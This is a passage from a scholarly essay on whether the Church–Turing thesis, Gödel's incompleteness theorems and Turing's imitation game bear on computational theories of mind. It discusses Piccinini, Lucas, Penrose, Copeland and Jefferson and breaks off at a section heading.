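Webb's defenders could reply that nerve cells are noisy. If noise makes nearby states indistinguishable, perhaps only finitely many differences between states affect behaviour. This may well be true, but it is a claim about nerve cells that the Church–Turing thesis does not support.

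The second argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He wrote in 1978 that a theory of the mind must divide it into simpler and simpler parts until it reaches parts that need no intelligence. Otherwise, the theory explains intelligence by putting a smaller intelligent being, or "homunculus", inside the head. Dennett compared the tasks of these simplest parts with the computations in Church's thesis, which "any fool can do". If the comparison holds, a Turing machine can perform every basic task in an acceptable theory of the mind.

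Piccinini accepts this for theories that use procedures to explain behaviour. A psychological theory that included a procedure nobody could spell out would contain a hidden homunculus. But a part can do its work without intelligence and without following a procedure. A heart valve, for example, opens when the pressure on one side is high enough. The psychologist Fred Attneave stated the rule against homunculi in 1961 without mentioning procedures or Church's thesis. Dennett is right that explanations should end in unintelligent parts, but those parts need not compute.

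### The physical Church–Turing thesis

The third argument uses a stronger premise. Brains are physical systems, so any limit on what physical systems can do also applies to brains. The physical Church–Turing thesis states such a limit, but writers use the name for two different claims. Piccinini calls them "modest" and "bold":

- **Modest:** a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical system can *compute*.
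- **Bold:** a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical system *does*, by computing or in any other way.

The modest version is plausible, but it applies only to systems that compute. It does not settle whether the brain, the solar system or the weather is such a system. If the brain does compute, the modest version implies that it computes nothing a Turing machine cannot.

The bold version covers the brain, but it is probably false as it stands. *Computation in Physical Systems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) gives the example of radioactive decay. Suppose someone watches a sample forever, writing 1 for each second in which an atom decays and 0 for every other second. If decay is truly random, the probability that some Turing machine prints the same endless sequence is zero, because there are far more sequences than machines. But the sample is not a super-powerful computer,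 because nobody can use it to find the value of a chosen function. A process counts as computing only if a user can choose the questions, read the answers, and get the same answers by repeating it.

Robin Gandy was perhaps the first to distinguish clearly between the Church–Turing thesis and the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a machine can, which he called "Thesis M" in 1980. He tried to establish Thesis M for discrete, deterministic machines by laying down four principles and proving that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any device satisfying them can. The principles limit how small a device's parts can be, how many kinds of part it can have and how fast signals can travel. They also require each change to depend only on its immediate surroundings.

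These conditions resemble the limits Turing placed on the human computer. But Gandy's devices can change many parts at once, while Turing's human computer changes one symbol at a time.

Gandy's theorem is sound, but his principles do not cover every machine of the kind he had in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they leave out some systems whose parts do not work in step. He also deliberately excluded machines that work with continuous quantities. It is doubtful at best that the principles cover nerve cells, because their firing rate varies continuously. A neuroscientist therefore cannot simply apply the theorem to the brain.

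In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. He called this a physical version of the Church–Turing principle, although Church and Turing had claimed nothing like it. Deutsch pointed out that the principle would be false if the universal computer were a Turing machine, because a classical physical system has a continuous range of possible states and a discrete machine cannot match them all perfectly. He therefore described a universal quantum computer and stated, without proof, that it could simulate everything the principle required. Standard quantum computers are much faster than ordinary ones at some tasks, but they cannot compute any additional functions.

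Copeland and Shagrir later reworded the principle to avoid the problem. In their version, which they name after Deutsch and the physicist Stephen Wolfram, a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the truth of this version as an open question. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that starts from computable conditions but then behaves in a way that would violate the principle, though nobody knows whether those conditions are physically possible.

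Even if a computer can simulate a system, some questions about the system may have no general method of solution. For example, a computer can follow a Turing machine step by step, but no program can determine in every case whether such a machine will ever stop. Similarly, in quantum physics, Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every material of a certain idealised type, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Cubitt admits that the models are somewhat artificial.

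### Machines that might do more

A "hypercomputer" is a machine that computes something no Turing machine can. The simplest one to describe is a Turing machine that completes each step in half the time of the step before. If the first step takes one moment, the second takes half a moment, the third a quarter, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, the machine completes infinitely many steps in two moments.

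Such a machine could determine whether any given Turing machine ever stops. It first writes 0 on a square reserved for the answer and then simulates the other machine. If the other machine stops, it changes the 0 to 1. After two moments, the square holds the answer.

Müller argues that this description is incomplete because an infinite series has no last step, so the program does not determine what is on the square after the series ends. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had made the same point about an imaginary lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely many times. One could add a rule that the square keeps whatever the machine last wrote there, but Müller thinks that machines with such a rule would also have to compute impossible things, such as the highest whole number. This objection does not seem decisive. The rule gives a clear result for the answer square, which changes at most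 once, even though a display that changes infinitely often has no final value to keep.

The physical problems are much more serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the main proposals for building a hypercomputer and finds none that anyone has shown to be workable:

- **Shrinking machines.** Each machine does some work and then builds a smaller, faster copy of itself. This is consistent with Newton's physics, but real machines cannot shrink for ever because matter consists of atoms.
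- **Machines near black holes.** Einstein's theory allows regions of space and time where a computer runs for ever while an observer on another path needs only a finite time to receive its result. A huge rotating black hole might contain one. But a computer that runs for ever will almost certainly break down, and the nearest suitable black hole is probably out of reach.
- **Neural networks with exact weights.** Hava Siegelmann showed that a network of simple units can go beyond Turing machines if the strengths of its connections are real numbers of unlimited precision.

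Siegelmann's networks get their extra power from connection strengths that can be any real number. A real number has infinitely many binary digits, so there is one whose *n*th digit is 1 if the *n*th Turing machine stops and 0 if it does not. Anyone who could set a connection to exactly that strength and read off the digits would know which Turing machines stop. Müller thinks that Siegelmann's work gives good reason to believe such analogue devices are possible. The encyclopedia is more convincing on this point, because nobody can build or measure anything with unlimited precision. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) suggests distinguishing machines from models of machines, and Siegelmann's result is about a model. Ordinary analogue computers need only approximate measurements, so they are not counterexamples.

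The brain is still unlikely to be a hypercomputer. Piccinini sees little reason to think that something as small as a neural mechanism can access the exotic resources that hypercomputer designs require. The modest physical thesis is therefore probably true of brains, meaning that if they compute, they compute only what Turing machines can.

### Simulating a storm

If a Turing machine can simulate every physical system as accurately as we like, that would help the simulation claim, because a program that modelled a brain closely enough could type the sort of replies a person types. But the program might have to be far too large or slow to be useful.

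Simulating the brain on a computer would not support the explanation claim, because a computer can also simulate a storm. A weather program divides the air into cells, stores the temperature, pressure and wind in each as numbers, and calculates new numbers for a few minutes later. The program computes, but the storm does not look anything up or follow instructions. Searle is right that a computer might simulate the brain in the same sense as it simulates the weather or the New York stock market, and that this leaves open whether brain processes are computations.

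This is easy to miss because "simulate" has two meanings. When a universal machine simulates another Turing machine, it computes exactly the same function. When a program simulates a storm, it produces an approximate description of what the storm will do. Storms are chaotic, so small errors grow quickly and a forecast stays close to the real weather for only a short time.

Piccinini finds the ambiguity in Chalmers's 1996 remark that the laws of physics are probably computable and that we therefore ought to be able "to simulate human behavior computationally". Piccinini reads this as an argument for computationalism. By itself, the remark supports only simulation in the weaker sense, in which the weather can also be simulated.

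Arguing from physics in general has a further problem. Computationalists wanted to explain what is special about mental processes by proposing that the brain computes while most other things do not. If the brain counts as computing merely because it obeys computable laws, then so do stomachs and rivers, and the proposal no longer explains anything about minds in particular.

Keeping the distinction requires an account of implementation, the relation between an abstract computation and the physical system that carries it out. Searle doubts that such an account can succeed, and argues that whether something computes depends on how an observer interprets it. A newer version of *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates the difficulty with a rock that warms in the morning sun. If we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock seems to carry out a simple computation that alternates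 between two states.

In 2024, Neal Anderson and Piccinini proposed a test to exclude the rock. A computer's physical state should reveal no more about the course of the computation than the corresponding symbol does. The rock fails because its exact temperature shows whether it has reached the first 0 or the second, which the symbol 0 does not show. Whether brains pass such a test depends on how they work, and the Church–Turing thesis cannot settle that.

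### Was Turing talking about machines after all?

The argument so far has relied on a narrow reading of the Church–Turing thesis, as a claim only about human calculation. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland calls it a "myth" that Turing set out a principle about the limits of all machines. Müller defends the wider reading, which he calls the traditional one. On the first page of the 1936 paper, Turing wrote that a number is computable "if its decimal can be written down by a machine". Müller suspects that people adopt the narrow reading mainly to avoid attributing a false claim to Church and Turing.

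Müller also relies on Turing's 1947 remark equating "rule of thumb" processes with machine processes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, in the same lecture, Turing defined a "machine process" as one that "the type of machine I was considering" in 1936 could carry out. That type was the Turing machine, so the remark restates the narrow thesis. This seems a good answer, and there is no clear evidence that Turing ever accepted the wider claim.

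Winning this dispute would not help a computationalist much. Müller's wider thesis covers only machines that follow algorithms in discrete steps, and explicitly leaves analogue machines aside. A computationalist would still have to show that the brain follows an algorithm before applying the thesis to it.

A footnote in Toby Ord's *Hypercomputation* raises the possibility that Turing's 1950 paper implies that even mathematicians who use insight cannot do more than Turing machines. Turing may have believed this by 1950, but his 1936 arguments deliberately excluded insight, so they can't support it.

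Petters and Jung (2024) think that even the correct thesis misleads cognitive scientists. In *We Should Only Look for the Computational Mind…*, they point out that the thesis concerns closed calculations, in which all the input arrives at the start and the output comes at the end. People act while the world changes around them, and what they do affects what they perceive next. Petters and Jung list seven ways in which a system can differ from a Turing machine, including interaction, working in real time and doing several things at once. They do not claim that any of these lets a system compute a function that a Turing machine cannot.

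Petters and Jung compare the thesis to a rule that all bricks are equally good for building. Even if the rule were true, it would not make all houses equivalent. The comparison works well for timing. One program may take a second to compute a function and another a century, and only the faster one could control a hand that catches a ball. But Petters and Jung seem to go too far when they say that interactive systems cannot be reduced to Turing machines. Turing's wheel with a lever takes a new input every second, and a simple table still describes everything it does.

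### An empirical hypothesis

Piccinini allows that the thesis can bear on computationalism, but only after a discovery about the brain. If neuroscientists discover that the brain follows rote procedures, the Church–Turing thesis implies that a Turing machine could follow them too. If they discover that it computes in some broader sense, the modest physical thesis implies that a Turing machine could compute the same functions. And if they discover that the brain is a hypercomputer, the modest physical thesis is false.

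A successful computer model of a group of nerve cells does not show that the cells compute. Neuroscientists rely heavily on computer models for the same reason meteorologists do. The equations that describe complicated systems rarely have exact solutions, so scientists use computers to approximate them. Piccinini noted in 2007 that much of the most rigorous work in theoretical neuroscience gave computation no explanatory role. To support a computational explanation of the mind, researchers would have to show that neural mechanisms carry out particular computations and that those computations explain what people can do.

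## Do the limits of computation show that minds are not machines?

Turing introduced the universal machine in a paper that also proved that no machine can solve certain problems. Critics can use this proof to argue against a computational account of mind. If people can answer questions that no machine can, then human minds are not Turing machines, and the explanation claim is false for at least part of what people do. Turing called this the "mathematical objection" and replied to it several times after the war.

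### A machine that does the opposite

Some machines eventually answer "Yes" and others never do. Suppose a machine checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and answers "Yes" if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture there is no such number, so anyone who could tell whether this machine will ever answer "Yes" could settle the conjecture. A general method for making such predictions would settle many other mathematical questions in the same way.

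No machine can make such predictions in every case. To see why, suppose that a machine D could. Given the code number of any machine, D correctly predicts whether that machine, started on a blank tape, will ever answer "Yes". We could then build D into another machine, C, which takes a machine's code number and does the following:

1. It works out the code of a slightly longer machine, which writes the given number on its blank tape and then behaves like the machine with that number.
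2. It runs D on this new code.
3. If D predicts a "Yes", C stops without answering. If D predicts that there will never be a "Yes", C answers "Yes".

So C finds out what D predicts a machine will do with its own number, and then does the opposite if the machine is C itself. Now give C its own number:

| D's prediction about C | What C then does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It will answer "Yes" | Stops without answering | The prediction is wrong |
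| It will never answer "Yes" | Answers "Yes" | The prediction is wrong |
| None, however long C waits | Waits for ever | There is no prediction |

We assumed that D always predicts correctly, but D fails in every row, so no such machine exists.

The last row matters most for the debate about minds. Suppose D is a real machine that never predicts wrongly but sometimes gives no prediction. Then C must wait for ever for D's prediction, so it never answers "Yes". We have worked out a fact about C that D cannot work out, but only because we knew that D never predicts wrongly.

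Turing thought that this sort of proof by contradiction, though perfectly sound, might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". In 1936 he preferred to use a machine that only copies figures from other machines. It tests each code number in turn to see whether the corresponding machine prints for ever. It copies the first figure printed by the first machine that does, the second figure printed by the second, and so on. Eventually it reaches its own number. If it is the fiftieth such machine, it must calculate its own first fifty figures and copy the fiftieth, which is the figure it is trying to find, so it gets stuck. With a working test it would never get stuck, so no such test exists. Turing then extended the result to the question whether a machine ever prints a particular symbol, which is essentially the question about "Yes".

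### From machines to Gödel's theorem

The same construction leads to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose D uses a formal system that is strong enough to verify any finite calculation and whose proofs a machine can check. D alternates between two tasks. It runs the machine in question and predicts "Yes" if that machine answers "Yes". It also searches the system for a proof that the machine will never answer "Yes", and if it finds one, it predicts that the machine won't.

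If the system is consistent, D cannot be wrong. A machine that answered "Yes" would leave a finite record that the system could verify, and this would contradict any proof that it never answers. So D gives no prediction about C, which means that C never answers "Yes" and that the system cannot prove this. Logicians call such a statement, true but unprovable in the system, a Gödel sentence. Gödel's own example, built from arithmetic, amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system."

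Gödel's second theorem states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The system can reproduce the reasoning above, so it can prove that *if* it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. If it could also prove its consistency, it could prove the Gödel sentence, which is impossible.

Turing's result goes further than Gödel's in one respect. As Cooper points out, Gödel showed that not all mathematical truths can be proved from axioms, but Church and Turing showed that there is no general method for telling which statements can be.

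### The mathematical objection

In the 1950 paper, Turing imagined an interrogator who describes a machine and asks whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question. If the described machine is related in the right way to the machine playing the game, the player will answer wrongly or not at all. According to the objection, this proves that machines have a disability "to which the human intellect is not subject". In an account written in 1941, the logician Emil Post recalled reaching a similar conclusion in 1921.

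The objection would hardly help an interrogator identify the machine in the imitation game. The interrogator would need the machine's complete program, and a human player given a question containing a billion-digit description would probably not answer correctly either. *The mathematical objection to artificial (machine) intelligence* (2025) also points out that machines could be intelligent even if some people surpassed them at mathematics. But a single thing that people can do and machines cannot would be a problem for a computational theory of how human minds work.

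Turing's short answer was that his opponents had only stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He did not want to dismiss them on that ground alone, because the feeling of superiority over a machine that must answer wrongly is "no doubt quite genuine". But he argued that people give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased about it, and that each "petty triumph" is over only one machine. For any given machine, he wrote, there might be a cleverer person, but there might also be an even cleverer machine.

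Turing had already given human error more weight in his 1947 lecture, where he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." A machine that must never be wrong will sometimes give no answer at all, but we could instead let it give occasional wrong answers, as mathematicians do when they try out new techniques.

A simple example, which is not Turing's, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a machine first predicts that any machine we describe to it will never answer "Yes", then runs that machine and withdraws the prediction if a "Yes" comes. Its final prediction is right in every case, even for a machine built to contradict the first prediction. But we can never be sure that a prediction it has not withdrawn is final.

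Hodges concludes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Gödel's theorem becomes irrelevant once we admit the possibility of mistakes. This is slightly too strong, because a machine that must commit to one final answer will still fail on some questions. But admitting mistakes does remove the supposed contrast between machines and people, who have not shown that they can answer all such questions correctly either.

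### Lucas's argument

The best-known version of the objection is by the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. If the argument succeeds, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out, the computational theory of mind is false. It has four steps:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
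2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence as true.
3. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can.

Lucas later said that he could have used Turing's theorem, which is easier to prove and applies directly to machines. He chose Gödel's because it gave him "something more", as he explained in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 2003), a retrospect on the original paper. Gödel's theorem raises the question of truth as well as that of what a machine can do.

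Lucas had a good answer to Turing's remark about petty triumphs. He was asking whether any one machine could be an adequate model of a mind, not whether minds are better than machines. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist proposes a machine and Lucas looks for something it cannot do. The mechanist may propose a better machine, but Lucas can find a Gödel sentence for that one too. Adding an operation that produces Gödel sentences does not help, because the enlarged machine has a Gödel sentence of its own.

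But a machine could take Lucas's side of the game. Writing down the Gödel sentence of a given system is routine, so a program could do it and defeat every consistent machine the mechanist proposed except itself. Lucas would do better than the program only if no machine were equivalent to him, which is the point in dispute.

C. H. Whiteley's reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His well-known example is roughly "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Anyone else can see that the sentence is true and assert it, but Lucas cannot do so without contradicting himself. This limitation is not evidence that Lucas is less intelligent than his critics, or that his mind works differently from theirs.

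### Knowing that a system is consistent

Lucas's third step is the weakest. Gödel's theorem shows that the Gödel sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove this conditional itself. To assert the sentence outright, a person must also know that the system is consistent. That is easy to know for a small, familiar system, but Lucas's argument requires the person to know it for whatever system the mechanist proposes as a model of the whole human mind.

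The American philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas replied that people are fallible rather than inconsistent. In an ordinary formal system, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, but people who contradict themselves try to correct the mistake rather than go on to assert anything at all. Lucas also thought it reasonable for us to assert our own consistency on informal grounds, since we must assume it "if thought is to be possible at all".

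This is a fair description of people, but it does not establish the third step, because we can assume that we are consistent without knowing it. Lucas himself mentioned early set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense and turned out to be contradictory.

The reply is also a problem for his first step. In the 1950 paper Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a machine departs from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which it types something false. A machine can follow its table perfectly while typing "0 = 1" over and over. So the rules a machine follows need not be rules of valid inference, and its statements need not form a consistent system. If a brain computes, its computations might produce guesses, prejudices and slips as well as theorems.

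The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that would adopt some unproved statements as axioms and drop them if they led to contradictions. Lucas answered that if the machine follows definite rules for this, we can find a Gödel sentence for the enlarged system. But his method works only if some machine could list all the statements that the first one finally keeps. The machine that withdraws its predictions is a counterexample, because no machine can list the predictions it will never withdraw. Such machines have limits too, but Lucas's argument in this form does not apply to them.

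### Penrose and human error

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. An algorithm is sound if everything it establishes is true.

Suppose that mathematicians used such an algorithm and knew that it was sound. They could construct a machine that stands to the algorithm as C stands to D, and would know that this machine never answers "Yes". The algorithm could not establish this, so it would not include all their methods. This reasoning is correct, but mathematicians might still use an algorithm that is not quite sound, or one that is sound although they cannot know it.

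Penrose argues against the first possibility by denying that human error is significant. As a Platonist about mathematics, he holds that mathematical truths exist independently of us and that mathematicians can come to see them. Individuals make mistakes but can recognise and correct them, so for Penrose what matters is what mathematicians can see in principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Martin Davis rejects this and endorses Turing's view that mathematicians do not see the truth infallibly.

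Davis seems to be right. Even if mathematical truths exist independently of us, our way of finding them may still be prone to error. Mathematicians' ability to correct mistakes shows that their methods improve, but not that a perfectly sound method underlies them. A program can also check its work and withdraw an earlier answer.

Penrose later offered a version in which mathematicians do not have to examine the algorithm to conclude that it is sound. They suppose that they are a particular machine, and infer that the machine is sound from their confidence in their own soundness. Chalmers replied that this confidence causes the problem. A reasoner who is certain of being sound in this way can derive a contradiction from that certainty, whether or not the reasoner is a machine.

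Oracle machines provide further evidence that the argument is not specifically about computation. Turing had shown in 1939 that even a machine with an oracle cannot answer some questions, and Penrose admitted that his argument works against oracle machines "almost without change". He suggested that human understanding might not match any particular oracle machine. But Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, replies that whatever set of problems people can solve, we can describe an oracle machine that solves exactly those, and then apply the argument to it. An argument that rules out every definite account of what mathematicians can do gives us little reason to reject computational accounts in particular. Penrose's hope that the brain uses some uncomputable physical process would therefore not easily escape the argument.

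### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorem in a 1951 lecture at Brown University. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human mind could ever solve, or both.

If one consistent machine could output everything that human mathematicians could ever prove, that machine would have a Gödel sentence, which would be true but which people could never prove by any method. Such problems can be expressed as equations. Yuri Matiyasevich later completed a proof that no machine can decide in every case whether an equation of this kind has a whole-number solution.

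Gödel preferred the first alternative. Like David Hilbert, he believed that mathematicians can in principle solve every mathematical problem. If they can, the mind is not a machine. Copeland rightly identifies this belief as the extra premise required to refute mechanism with Gödel's theorem. Penrose does not clearly accept the premise, since he allows that people may be unable to tell whether some Turing machines will ever stop.

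*The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions* (2020) objects even to the cautious version, which Gödel treated as an established mathematical fact, because a mathematical theorem cannot by itself settle a question about human minds. The criticism is fair. Real mathematicians prove only finitely many theorems, and a machine can print any finite list. Gödel therefore has to imagine mathematicians with unlimited time, paper and successors, and assume that there is a definite answer to what they would eventually prove. A Turing machine's table determines what it will eventually print, but nobody has anything comparable for the human race.

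### Minds that keep learning

Turing had some sympathy with Gödel's optimism. In the 1947 lecture he said that a mathematician faced with a difficult formula would "search around and find new methods of proof", and ought eventually to reach a decision about it. Piccinini (2003), in *Alan Turing and the Mathematical Objection*, takes such remarks as evidence that Turing thought people can prove an unlimited number of mathematical truths by inventing new rules, so that no single Turing machine could generate everything a human mathematician produces. Turing nevertheless hoped to program a computer that could discover new rules as people do.

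Copeland calls a similar view the "multi-machine picture of mind". In this picture, a mind is equivalent to some Turing machine at each stage of its development, but learning changes which one. Copeland and Oron Shagrir developed this interpretation in *Turing versus Gödel on computability and the mind* (2013), partly to defend Turing against Gödel's 1972 charge that he had treated the mind as static. The 2025 paper on the mathematical objection also concludes that the machine in Turing's game is an "enhanced" machine rather than a static one.

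This fits what Turing wrote about education better than a finished program does. In a lecture from about 1951, he called the danger of mistakes "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to find an entirely new method. It also explains his confidence that there might always be a cleverer machine. Lucas demanded that the mechanist stick to one machine, but a machine that learns can keep acquiring new methods of proof.

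Hao Wang's reply to Gödel also reveals a gap in this picture. If the mind grows in a computable way, a single machine can simulate every stage of its growth, and that machine will have a Gödel sentence. Turing's child machine, whose table never changed, could avoid this limit only because its lessons came from outside.

Copeland suggests that randomness might have been Turing's uncomputable ingredient, since Turing wanted learning machines to include a random element. This would explain why no Turing machine could predict the series of stages, but not why the later stages would prove more truths. Tossing a coin to decide whether to accept an axiom can produce an uncomputable series of choices, many of them bad. Teachers who already know better methods would help the machine more, but then we need to explain how the teachers found those methods.

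### A program nobody could prove sound

The most lasting result of the debate may be a limit on what a computational mind could know about itself. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that Lucas needs to know which formal system he is dealing with before he can construct its Gödel sentence. Wright (1995), in *Intuitionists Are Not Turing Machines*, calls this kind of objection "widely accepted". People might be Turing machines but be unable to find out which ones, or they might find a description of the right machine but be unable to prove that the machine is sound.

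Gödel agreed that his theorem leaves this possibility open. He wrote to Wang in 1972 that there might be a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition, and that people might even discover it empirically. But they could not prove that it was equivalent, or even that all its theorems about whole numbers were correct. Neuroscientists would be no worse off with such a machine than with other empirical theories, which they also accept without mathematical proof.

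*Will AI Succeed?* observes that no proof that cognition is uncomputable is generally accepted, as Turing's theorem is. The mathematical objection therefore does not refute the explanation claim, but its failure to do so does not support the claim either. A mathematician could make mistakes, learn new methods and be unable to prove that those methods will never lead to a contradiction, whether or not the mathematician's brain works by computing.

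## Does success in the imitation game show that a machine thinks?

Some critics would accept Turing's reply to the mathematical objection, and even that a machine might one day play the imitation game perfectly, but still deny that the machine would be thinking. If they are right, the simulation claim could be true without supporting the sufficiency claim. Turing clearly thought success in the game would matter, but readers disagree about what it would show.

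### Definition, evidence or thought experiment?

In 1956 Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy described the game as a definition of thinking. On their account, Turing held that a machine can think if it answers questions well enough to deceive a human questioner for a reasonable time. They called the definition "operational", meaning that it identifies a property with the result of a measurement, as if intelligence were whatever an intelligence test measures. They also called it behaviouristic, because it mentions only what the machine does. Turing gave them some excuse for this reading by proposing to replace the question whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

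Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper, replies that nothing in the text supports reading the game as a definition of thinking. Turing raised the objection that a machine might do something that ought to count as thinking but is very different from what people do. Such a machine would lose the game, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. Turing called the objection very strong, and answered only that we need not worry about it if some machine does play well. So he took success to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and a definition must give a condition that is both. Copeland compares success to spontaneous breathing, which is enough to show that a person is alive, though a person can also be alive without it.

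Turing was more explicit in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion in which he, the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite, Max Newman and Geoffrey Jefferson argued about the question for nearly 45 minutes. When Jefferson asked him to define thinking, Turing said that he did not want to, and that if he had to, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He thought it more important to separate the properties of a brain that matter from those that do not, such as its having "the consistency of cold porridge". Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that several listeners complained about the lack of a definition.

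Turing then described a new version of the game. A jury, whose members should not be experts on machines, questions one hidden player at a time. The jury does this many times, and the player is sometimes a man, so the jurors cannot just answer "machine" every time. The machine may pause before it answers or make spelling mistakes. It passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury. To avoid begging the question, Turing suggested calling machines that pass "Grade A" machines. He said that whether a machine could pass was not the same question as whether machines think, but that it was near enough for the discussion.

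Copeland prefers the 1950 arrangement, because jurors who meet one player at a time are so determined not to be fooled that they often take people for machines. In a contest at Dartmouth College in 2000, jurors made this mistake ten times and never took a program for a person. In the 1950 arrangement, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two players is human, so taking the human for a machine means also taking the machine for the human.

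Even if the game does not define thinking, success in it may be evidence of thinking, as a fever is evidence of an infection. The philosopher James Moor defended this view in 1976. He held that success would give us good reason to believe that a machine thinks, but that we might change our minds if we learned something surprising about how it worked. Moor also noticed a problem in Turing's position, which Shieber (2007) discusses in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. If the question "Can machines think?" is too meaningless to discuss, nobody can judge whether the question about the game is a good replacement for it. Shieber points out that a test of how well machines calculate square roots would be a bad replacement. We know this only because we already have some idea of what thinking is.

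In other work, Proudfoot has argued that Turing treated intelligence roughly as some philosophers treat colour. On their view, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light, and there is no further question of whether it is really red. Similarly, a machine would be intelligent if it seemed so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. This fits Turing's 1948 remark that intelligence depends partly on the observer's state of mind. In the broadcast he added that when people can see cause and effect at work in the brain, they call it "unimaginative donkey-work" instead of thinking. He said this made it tempting to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand. Newman compared this to the mosaics in the old churches of Ravenna, which are beautiful pictures from a distance but look like little coloured stones through binoculars.

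On this reading, it is difficult to say why the interrogator's impression should count when the programmer's does not. We have good reasons to judge colours in daylight, but a jury that may not look inside the machine seems to be judging in poor conditions, like someone judging the colour of a coat under a street lamp.

Gonçalves doubts that Turing was designing a practical test. The 1950 paper never fixes the number of interrogators, and it keeps changing who the players are, at one point using two machines. Gonçalves compares this with the physicist Ernst Mach's account of thought experiments, in which the experimenter gradually varies the conditions. For example, a stone falls to the ground from every height we have tried, and we have no reason to expect the attraction to stop if we raised the stone as far as the moon, so the moon should tend to fall to the earth too. In the same way,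 Turing went from one machine imitating another, which universality guarantees, to a machine imitating a person.

This reading explains the loose design of the game better than the others do, though Turing did write about eventually doing the experiment. But it is less helpful for deciding what success would show. Mach's example works because nobody has a reason to expect a break between the stone and the moon, whereas Turing's critics thought they had a reason to expect one between machines and people.

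On balance, Moor's reading is the most useful because it is consistent with Turing's refusal to define thinking and explains why he cared whether a machine would actually succeed.

### Jefferson's sonnet

Jefferson had presented the critics' case in June 1949, in a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons. He said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so. He thought a machine might signal pleasure, "an easy contrivance", but could not feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. *The Times* reported the lecture the next day. Turing told the paper that the comparison was perhaps a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

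He replied seriously in the 1950 paper, asking how anyone could know that other people think. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. Each of us would then have to doubt that anyone else thinks, a position philosophers call solipsism. Instead of arguing about this continually, Turing wrote, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected Jefferson to accept the game as a test rather than become a solipsist.

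Turing also pointed out that examiners already play the game, without the second player, to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". According to Gonçalves, Jefferson's lecture had quoted Descartes on parrots, which repeat only what they have been taught, and Turing marked the passage in his copy. In Turing's imaginary oral examination, a machine has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. It rejects "a winter's day", which would scan, because nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner replies that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call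 a machine an easy contrivance if it could keep answering like this.

The oral examination is a good answer to the suggestion that such conversation could be a mere trick. The argument about solipsism is weaker, because one can doubt that a digital computer thinks without doubting that other people do. Other people have brains like our own and grew up in much the same way, so anyone who knows that they think has some reason to believe that other people do too. A digital computer lacks this similarity. Proudfoot would reply that we do not inspect our neighbours' brains before deciding that they think, and that we should not set a higher standard for computers. But we can skip that inspection partly because we already know what kind of thing our neighbours are.

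Turing wrote that there is some mystery about consciousness, including "something of a paradox" in any attempt to locate it, but that we need not solve this before answering his question. Braithwaite made a similar division in the broadcast, saying that the speakers were concerned with whether machines can think, not whether they can feel. This division is reasonable, but it limits what the game could show. A machine that reasons well in conversation might still have no feelings, and then it would have at most part of what we normally mean by a mind.

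Jefferson's words "because of" raise another problem, about what produces the sonnet. Even a critic who does not care about emotions can ask how a machine arrives at its answers. Newman understood the rules to forbid this, saying in the broadcast that the judges may not "go behind the scenes and criticise the method".

### A machine that looks everything up

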